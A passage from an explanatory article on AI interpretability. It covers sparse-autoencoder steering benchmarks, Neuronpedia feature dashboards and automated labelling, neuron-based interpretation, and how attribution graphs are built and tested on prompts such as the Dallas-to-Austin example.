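The bridge demo didn't show whether steering can do anything that simply asking the model can't. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared steering with asking on 500 concepts for each layer studied, using two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its reply. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to pick the best one, and scored the replies to the other half.

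Another language model judged each reply. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The researchers combined the points with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with 2, 2 and 1 points gets an overall score of 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent but useless pretzel recipe full of references to bridges could get 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, which would make its overall score 0. Some of Golden Gate Claude's most entertaining replies might have scored zero for the same reason.

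| Method | Average score, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| A prompt asking for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| A direction trained on labelled examples to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.239 |
| A sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Autoencoder features did badly here, and so did most other ways of steering. Four methods that the table leaves out scored even lower, and only the trained direction came close to LoRA. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their concepts came from Neuronpedia's automated labels, which tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A useful feature can therefore score low because its label was wrong.

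They tried to correct for this by using labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So a feature can be better at detecting a concept without being better at making the model write about it.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

These averages are hard to reconcile with the success of Golden Gate Claude. A later project tried to explain the discrepancy by reproducing the demo on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The developers found a feature in layer 15 of 32 that activated most strongly on texts clearly about the tower.

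The right steering strength was hard to find, and it varied with the question. On Neuronpedia, when asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

The developers then tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts. The best strength added a vector about half as long as a typical activation in that layer, and performance dropped quickly at higher or lower strengths. It set the feature to about twice its highest value in ordinary text, compared with ten times for Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature. It isn't clear why the multiple could be so much higher in Claude.

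They tested the model at the best steering strength on 400 prompts and scored it the same way as AxBench. It got 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency, with an overall average of 0.44. The same model without steering, when told to mention the tower in every reply, averaged 1.67.

Clamping the feature led to more mentions of the tower than adding to it did, without making the replies less fluent. Wu and colleagues, however, had found clamping less effective on the Gemma models. The developers suspect clamping worked better here because it overrides other features that suppress mentions of the tower, but they didn't test this. Penalising repeated words and making the choice of words less random made the replies more fluent.

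Steering two tower features at once, and then eight, spread over several layers, gave only a slightly better overall score than steering one. This seems to conflict with Paint With Ember, where the cat's head needed a blend of features. Perhaps the cat features covered different parts of the head, while the tower features largely duplicated one another. The optimisation was also noisy, so the developers may have missed a better combination.

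### Coffee, coffins and other surprises

While the Eiffel Tower project followed one concept closely, Ronge and colleagues tried many features, also on Llama 3.1 8B and with autoencoders available through Neuronpedia. They first reproduced Anthropic's basic result. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The ordinary model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and turning up the feature changed the answer to coffee. More abstract features also worked, including one for regret and sadness and one for phrases like "would have".

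Then they looked for cases where the method failed, and found them easily. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". Turning it down made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Steering arguably worked quite precisely here, and the label was the problem. A "Morocco" feature similarly responded to "morsel" and "morals".

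In other cases the label seemed reasonable and the output was still odd:

| Label of the feature | Strength | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1 | Its favourite sport was soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | Its favourite sport was tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Its favourite drink was coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | Its favourite drink was hot tea, with coffee mentioned afterwards |
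| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | An example of a bird was the American robin |

Choosing between features was just as difficult. Layer 18 alone had five features about coffee, with labels that mentioned café culture or cultural significance, for example. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and checked whether each feature was most active on the terms written for it. The features generally weren't, so the labels weren't a good way to choose between them. Three features in different layers had the same label but behaved differently. A feature labelled as about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

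Ronge and colleagues looked for failures, just as Anthropic had picked out successes, so neither set of examples shows how common failures are. They also used a small model and completions of only 70 tokens. They argue that safety requires reliability, so a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern. This is a fair argument against relying on such features as a safeguard, but a weaker one against the research, because a scientist can still learn from a feature after checking that it works.

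### Detecting a concept and producing it

Some researchers think the main problem is that people choose the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make the model write something. They identify output features by turning a feature up strongly after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checking whether the words it should promote become more likely, which takes a single run of the model.

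Two features from Gemma-2 illustrate the difference. An input feature was active on the word "primary". Turned up to high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing about primary things. An output feature for hair was not particularly active on hair words, but at the right strength it led to a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In random samples from every layer, features tended to be one kind or the other, rarely both. Input features were mostly in early layers and output features in late ones.

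Neuronpedia's labels mostly come from the texts where a feature is active, so a visitor who searches for "hair" could miss the feature that is best at making the model write about hair.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B without the features that did poorly on their check. Steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers, up from the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Not all of that gain came from choosing better features, because Arad and colleagues' rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filter improved those scores by about 86% and 21%. Prompting scored about 1.07 in both cases.

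Better labels help as well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to users' tags for their questions on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. After filtering out rare tags and features that seemed unable to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each site they used and chose a strength for each feature. On several sites, the features did about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but not as well as prompting. Removing the filter for features' effects made little difference. They nevertheless describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than for products.

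That doesn't necessarily contradict Arad and colleagues, who found that the texts where a feature is active are a poor guide to how well it steers. The two studies measured different things. Arad and colleagues checked whether a feature was active on the same words it promotes, while Jørgensen and Hansen checked whether it was active throughout posts on a topic and mostly inactive elsewhere. The second pattern is a much better sign that the feature represents the topic and not a string of letters.

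In general, how understandable features are is only weakly linked to how well they steer a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and ranked them by how well a language model could label their features and by how well the features steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that for two autoencoders picked at random, the one with clearer features also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the features that steered best, the relationship disappeared.

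A feature that produces its intended concept may still have side effects, as the anti-abortion feature did. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether these can be predicted. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured how consistent the feature's effects were and how much it changed other features. Statistics collected before steering, such as how crowded the space around a feature's direction was, partly predicted both. The best predictors differed from model to model, so a rule that finds features with few side effects in one model may not work in another. Choosing features by these statistics reduced the effects on other features in both GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, but made steering more consistent only in GPT-2-small.

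The replies to AxBench show that well-chosen features can steer reasonably well. But filtering improves the average partly by leaving out concepts whose features fail, so the replies don't show that a visitor can steer towards any concept they like. For example, someone who wants a model to talk about lighthouses may not find a good lighthouse feature.

### What one good example tells a visitor

Golden Gate Claude is weak evidence of how many features can steer a model well. Suppose only one feature in ten steers well. A team that tries 50 features would still have a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5% chance of finding at least one good example. If nine in ten steered well, the team would be practically certain to find one. The public would therefore be about equally likely to see an impressive demo in either case.

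A visitor who picks a feature at random on Neuronpedia gets much better evidence of how often steering works. The first try would have a 10% chance of success if steering worked for 10% of features and a 90% chance if it worked for 90%, so a success should shift the visitor's odds towards the higher rate by a factor of nine. The site's presets and the chats that other visitors share don't count for this, because people selected them.

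Failures are harder to interpret. If the Eiffel Tower feature at a strength of 8 has no effect on a question about business ideas, a visitor might conclude that it doesn't work, although the same setting makes the model describe itself as a metal structure when asked who it is. Only user studies could establish whether visitors make such mistakes, but a visitor can guard against them by trying several strengths and questions, and by writing down a prediction before reading each reply. It also helps to ask about something that only resembles the feature's label. A visitor who turns down a "coffee" feature and asks only about breakfast won't find out whether it also affects answers about coffins.

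## What can a visitor learn from a feature browser such as Neuronpedia?

Many of the labels that misled people in the steering experiments came from Neuronpedia, which also has most of the information a visitor needs to check them. A visitor can learn a fair amount from the site about when a feature is active, but less about what the model does with it. Browsing can also easily make features seem tidier than they are.

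### From a game to a research tool

Lin started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, and at first wanted to reach the general public. In *Neuronpedia*, Lin described a game that needed no technical knowledge and aimed to become the Wikipedia of neurons. Players looked at where a neuron was active and wrote an explanation, which a language model then scored. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

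That is a surprisingly good result for a game. Players had to commit to a guess and then saw how well it predicted the neuron's activity, which is close to a test of understanding. But Lin doesn't say how many players were lay people, and someone can describe well when a neuron is active without knowing what a neuron is.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and rebuilt the site for interpretability researchers. On 31 March 2025 he made the code public, along with more than four terabytes of data. The site's funders include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic. Anthropic also supplies several of the featured demos, so the site isn't fully independent of the laboratories whose work it displays. It also hosts less flattering work, such as AxBench, where steering with autoencoder features worked poorly.

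By late November 2026 Neuronpedia listed models from Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others. It did not list Claude, so visitors could not look up the original Golden Gate Bridge feature there. Much of the collection comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Chanin and colleagues put its size at more than 64 million features. The site's search box gives a figure of 50 million, which is either out of date or excludes some features.

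### Reading a dashboard

One Neuronpedia dashboard covers feature 4858, one of 16,384 in a dictionary for layer 24 of Gemma-2-9B. The feature relates to the word "release".

| Part of the page | What it shows | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Three phrases by three language models, such as "release or issuance" | A first guess about when the feature is active |
| Top activations | The texts where the feature is strongest, token by token | What the feature is most active on in one sample of text |
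| Positive logits | "release" (1.42) down to "releasing" (1.01) | A guess about which words the feature makes more likely |
| Negative logits | "RectangleBorder" (−0.70), the Dutch word for food (−0.61) | Here, nothing obvious |
| Activation density | 0.139% of tokens | How rare the feature is |
| Configuration | 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, and the name of the dataset | How far the rest of the page might apply to other kinds of text |
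| Test box | The feature's strength on whatever the visitor types | Whether a guess holds up on new text |

Logits are the model's scores for possible next tokens. To get the positive and negative lists, the site multiplies the feature's direction by the table the model uses to score tokens after its last layer. This skips the layers in between, which could strengthen the feature's effect, cancel it or turn it into something else. The negative list is often a distraction because some token has to come last in any ranking. Food words on that list don't show that Gemma represents food as the opposite of release.

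The three labels on this page all refer to the word "release", but they differ in the meaning they give the feature. Two describe "release" and its variants, while the third, "release or issuance", suggests that the feature might also be active when a band issues an album. A visitor can check this in a few seconds by typing such a sentence into the test box. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* calls this "a weak form of red teaming", which means deliberately looking for failures. It is weak because the visitor has to think of the right sentence. The test box is still the most instructive part of the page, because it is the only part that can show visitors that their interpretation of the feature is wrong.

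The labels match the promoted words on the "release" page, but not on every page. On another Neuronpedia dashboard, a feature in the small model Pythia-70M is labeled "instructions related to user interface interactions and layout adjustments", but the words it promotes include "nineteenth", "inquiry" and "Ontario". A visitor can't tell from the label and the promoted words whether the label is wrong or the feature really detects interface instructions and influences the output only through later layers. The second explanation is plausible because this feature comes from an early layer, where Arad and colleagues found mostly input features.

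### How a language model writes a label

Nobody can read the top texts of 50 million features, so language models write nearly all the labels. Neuronpedia's long-standing method comes from a 2023 OpenAI project on explaining neurons. Ronge and colleagues describe the general procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Collect texts where the feature is active, usually the strongest cases, and note its strength at each token.
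2. Ask a language model for a short phrase that describes what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the phrase and some other texts, and ask it to guess the feature's strength at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the true strengths. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The last two steps repeat the simulatability test, with a language model in place of a person. A label that hasn't been scored is still a guess, even if it is worded confidently.

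The method works badly when the clue to a feature's meaning lies outside the words where the feature is active. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that the old method labelled "citation numbers". In every top text, the token after the most active one was an 8. The feature apparently predicts an 8, and a new method that also shows the labelling model the next tokens produced the label "say 8". The old label for another feature mixed locations, political words and code. The new method used the words the feature promotes, which were all cities, and produced the label "cities". Lin expects the new method to be worse at detecting subtle patterns that run through long passages, though he hadn't found a case of this.

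A feature's label also depends on which model wrote it. GPT-3.5 labelled one GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia as concerning words with "ica" or "apestica", the second of which isn't a word. A later model's label mentioned only the suffix "ica".

The choice of texts also affects what a visitor can learn. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes adding a model trained only on Python code to Neuronpedia. The usual methods produced labels such as "snippets of code", which describes everything the model reads. After Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote new instructions for the labelling model, they got labels like "for loop and its iterable". The top examples were also hard to interpret until they replaced comments and names containing words the model had never learned. Anyone browsing the first version would have thought the model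 was much harder to interpret than it is.

### A label that fits only the strongest texts

Scoring catches many bad labels, but it tends to give too high a score to the common kind of label that fits only the texts where a feature is most active. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire describes a neuron in a language model that is strongly active on text about the Titanic. When it is weakly active, the text may be about other voyages, or about steam engines and other technology of the period, which the label "the Titanic" describes poorly.

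Suppose someone scores the label on five texts. The strengths here are invented:

| Text | True strength | Guess from the label "the Titanic" |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic's passenger list | 10 | 10 |
| The sinking of the Titanic | 8 | 10 |
| A steam engine from 1910 | 2 | 0 |
| A cake recipe | 0 | 0 |
| A football result | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 4. The correlation multiplies each text's two differences from the average, adds up the products, and divides by a measure of how much the columns vary:

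correlation = 100 ÷ √(88 × 120) = 0.97

The label misses one of the three texts where the neuron is active, and it still scores 0.97. If the neuron had been inactive on the steam engine text, the score would have been 0.99. Missing this weak activation barely lowers the score because correlation gives most weight to large values.

A list of top examples has the same bias in a stronger form. The "release" feature is active on 0.139% of about 3.1 million tokens, or roughly 4,400 places. Someone who reads the top 20 has seen fewer than one in 200 of them, and those 20 are the least typical. If the strongest 400 all fit the label but half of the other 4,000 didn't, the label would seem right in the top 20 but be wrong in about 45% of all cases. Anthropic warned in 2023, in a passage that Ronge and colleagues quote, that unrelated meanings "may be hiding in low activations". Visitors can correct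 for this by looking at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, as Templeton and colleagues did for the bridge feature.

Strong activations can also be misleading. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" and found it just as active on text about a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset, so the label described only one use of the word "exposure".

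A more basic worry is that a tidy page may reveal little about what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they hadn't corrected for running so many comparisons. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders can likewise yield plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Even an untrained network's activations depend on which word it is reading, so a feature that picks out "release" could turn up there too. A visitor who finds such a feature has learned that the information is present, but would need an experiment like clamping or ablation to find out whether the model uses it.

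### Should people browse neurons instead?

All of these features come from a second network. In October 2026 Goodfire began arguing that people could skip this network and study the model's own neurons. This was a change for the company, whose *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* had included an interactive map of learned features.

Neurons here are the units inside the feedforward blocks. Each one adds a fixed direction to the running total, multiplied by its activation, so it works much like a dictionary entry. The activation can be positive or negative, and researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

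Earlier results were much worse. In 2023 Anthropic rated neurons in a tiny model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median score was 0. OpenAI's project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He credits the difference to better tools and more modern models. He also thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation for many of the strange mixtures, and that neurons branch out from one meaning to related ones during training. One neuron began by responding to the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of texts might well think the neuron responded at random.

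The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata himself says. Like the Titanic label, it depends on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations one checks.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, along with a neuron atlas that the public can browse. They first tested whether weak activations matter in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If that holds generally, it is a good reply to the worry about steam engines, because the model barely uses the weak activations that the label may get wrong.

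They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a "coffee" description would pass it even if the neuron were also active on "coffin". In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions work on text nobody had used to write them, though this test also covers only strong activations.

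Critics soon questioned how general the results are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and wanted to see the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. People most need explanations in these cases, because a model's behaviour on ordinary text is already fairly easy to guess.

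inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the experiment with weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure also left out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its many small feedforward networks, called experts, and one further expert processes every token. Goodfire left that one untouched. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% in the paper.

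These numbers are also the best practical argument for learned features. The 286,000 neurons for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model average about 4,600 per layer across its 62 layers. The dictionary that contains the "release" feature has about 114 active features per token, few enough for a person to read all their labels, which isn't possible with 4,600. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and a dictionary always fails to reconstruct part of the activation.

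A learned feature can also capture a concept that the model has spread over many neurons, which models do seem to do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Features also did better than neurons in Templeton and colleagues' comparison of randomly chosen features and neurons, although that comparison used 2024 tools.

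Shone and Dunlap, who did their research in an Anthropic fellowship, largely favor using neurons to interpret models. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its automated label doesn't mention John, and a visitor who saw only the texts that activate it would conclude that it mixes scripture and hacking for no reason. In practical tests described in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them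 with trained methods.

So neurons are much more worth browsing than most researchers thought in 2023, but learned features aren't redundant. Neurons are part of the model itself, so they can't be artifacts of a second network. Neuronpedia, which originally catalogued neurons, now offers both. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. It also added *ICA Lens*, which uses a standard statistical method to find interpretable directions without training a large dictionary. Visitors need to make the same checks on neurons as on features, because neurons also have automated labels and top examples.

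### Who the site is for

In a 2025 announcement, Lin promised interpretability tools "for absolutely everyone, for free". The tools are free, but the pages are for people who already know the field. The "release" dashboard lists the feature's location in the model as "blocks.24.hook_resid_post" and the architecture as "jumprelu", and the name of the labelling method, "np_acts-logits-general", appears under two of the labels. In its *Gemma Scope 2* demo, Neuronpedia advises newcomers to start with an older, more beginner-friendly one. Google DeepMind likewise presented the underlying tools as a resource for AI safety researchers.

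Researchers in human-computer interaction also regard Neuronpedia as a tool for technical users. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of tools that assume familiarity with how models compute. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) classifies only three of eleven interfaces for looking inside AI models as being for lay users. It describes the tools on Neuronpedia as giving technical users a feel for a model's behaviour and for the details of the methods.

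Simpler wording would help, but probably not enough. Before designing their own tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used a method that shows which words rank highest at each layer of a model as it predicts the next word. Of the ten who finished, nine found signs of something interesting with their own prompts. One student entered pairs like "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:", and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers before the model produced "co", presumably for "copilot". But the student wasn't sure how to draw any firm conclusion about the model from this. Neuronpedia's visitors are likely to have the same difficulty. They can find a curious feature with one search, but to check its label they have to think of examples that might prove it wrong.

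## How is an attribution graph made, and how much of the model does it show?

An attribution graph is meant to show how a model gets from a question to an answer on a single prompt. A feature dashboard can't show this because it describes one feature at a time. The graph is always a partial account, and Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

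Anthropic published the method in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains and tests it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude. Two months later the company released free software that makes the graphs for open models, along with an interface on Neuronpedia where anyone can type a prompt and get a graph within a few seconds (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Visitors had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June, according to Lin, and more than 7,000 by August. That month, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Lin's organisation, Decode Research, published a joint review of the method, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025).

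### Replacing part of the model

The feedforward blocks are the main obstacle to following a model's steps. A sparse autoencoder can identify the features present before and after a block, but it can't show how the block produced the second set from the first. A transcoder imitates the block. It takes the block's input, activates a few features, and adds up their directions to predict the block's output. Researchers can then use the transcoder's weights to calculate how strongly an earlier feature contributes to a later one.

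To make a graph, they:

1. Run the original model on one prompt, and record its activations and its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one).
2. Replace the feedforward blocks with the transcoder's features.
3. Add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token, as an "error node".
4. Hold the attention patterns fixed at the recorded values.
5. Calculate the direct effect of every token, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the output.
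6. Prune the nodes and connections that matter least.
7. Group similar features by hand and name the groups.

The error nodes make up for whatever the other parts of the patched-up model get wrong, so its output on this prompt is exactly the same as the original's. The matching output therefore doesn't show that the other parts are right.

The transcoder can miss a large part of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues ran one without corrections on a small, 18-layer research model, its top next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts where the original model was wrong or gave its top token a probability above 80%. For Claude, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

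Anthropic's transcoders are "cross-layer", so a feature reads at one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. This makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But the shorter graph isn't necessarily more accurate. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the model itself does this, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

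### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Each connection, or edge, in the graph has a strength:

edge = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Here is a tiny version of the Dallas graph with invented numbers, where each row is one edge:

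| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Error | Texas | | 0.5 |
| Capital | Say a capital | 3 × 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Texas | Say Austin | 2.5 × 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | Say Austin | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Error | Say Austin | | 0.5 |
| Say Austin | "Austin" | 4 × 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Texas | "Austin" | 2.5 × 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Dallas | "Austin" | 4 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
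| Say a capital | "Austin" | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error | "Austin" | | 1.6 |

The Texas feature gets 2.0 from Dallas and 0.5 from an error node, so its activation is 2.5. The output "Austin" gets a total score of 8.0.

We measure Texas's influence on the answer by adding up its paths. Its direct edge supplies 1.0 of the 8.0 score, or 12.5%. It also supplies half the input to "say Austin", which supplies half the score, adding another 25%. The total is 37.5%. The same calculation gives Dallas 40%, made up of 30% through Texas and 10% straight to "Austin".

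The direct edge from Dallas is a shortcut, as if the model had learned to associate Dallas with Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found edges like this in Claude, and they conclude that two-step reasoning exists alongside shortcut reasoning. In its explanation for the public, Anthropic left out the shortcut and wrote that Claude was combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". Someone who read only that explanation would have a simpler picture of the model than the researchers had.

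The remaining influence comes from errors and can't be traced back to the prompt. In the example, errors account for about 34% of the influence, including those that act through Texas and "say Austin". The other 66% is the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt. On one real prompt, the 18-layer model's graph scored 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. This difference matters to Neuronpedia's visitors because the site's first graphs, for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, used separate transcoders.

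### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs are much bigger than this. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. By default, it keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It then removes the weaker edges between them, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

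Ameisen and colleagues show what different settings do to the graph for an invented acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study 55 nodes in an afternoon, but most people would need days for 236. The default seems a reasonable compromise, but Ameisen and colleagues say they chose it by hand.

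Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers combine features into groups called supernodes. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. Grouping is hard to avoid because transcoders split concepts so finely. When the researchers found twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

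Grouping also gives the analyst a lot of freedom. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Including it is defensible because the feature did help on this prompt, but a reader who sees only the box labelled "Michael Jordan" wouldn't know this. Names can also be wrong. When the researchers studied addition from text examples alone, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They found such mistakes because they could check every two-digit sum, which isn't possible for a concept like "harmful request".

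Researchers make all of these choices before they draw the simplified diagrams in the papers. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but boring, such as one for "this is a maths problem". The completeness scores above therefore apply to the pruned graphs, not to the simplified diagrams.

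Anthropic said in March 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours. Its researchers had tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Other researchers have kept working on the problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes clustering features to reduce the work, and *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process, including the descriptions of the groups. *ADAG* traces the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need a transcoder. Automation would make the groupings more consistent between analysts, but they could still be misleading.

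### Why a graph is only a hypothesis

The graph describes the patched-up model, which could reach the same answer as the original through different steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing features in Claude itself. They chose and named the groups of features before measuring the results, which kept them from adjusting their explanation to fit.

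In the invented example, setting Texas to zero should lower "say Austin" from 4 to 2 and the score for "Austin" from 8 to 5. It should not change "say a capital", which gets no input from Texas. In the real tests, when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named other states' capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Claude answered with something that wasn't a capital.

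Swapping the state is a harder test because it should produce one particular answer. The researchers made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a group of California features. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger activation.

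The invented numbers help explain why the strength matters. Suppose we switch off Texas and set California to 2.5, giving it the same weights towards "Sacramento" that Texas had towards "Austin". California and "say a capital" together give "say Sacramento" an activation of 3.5. The two direct edges add 1.0 and 0.6, so "Sacramento" scores 5.1, just ahead of "Austin" at 5.0. The swap barely works because the shortcut from Dallas and the errors still push the output towards "Austin". In practice, the researchers pushed the suppressed features below zero instead of just switching them off.

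The swap is strong evidence that Claude can use an intermediate state to choose a capital. It is weaker evidence of how much Claude normally relies on that step, because a strong enough intervention could override a shortcut that usually contributes much to the answer.

The tests also have general problems. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, and they tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the biggest effect. Their procedure holds the earlier layers at fixed values, so certain effects on features there automatically match the graph. They therefore consider changes in Claude's answers the best evidence.

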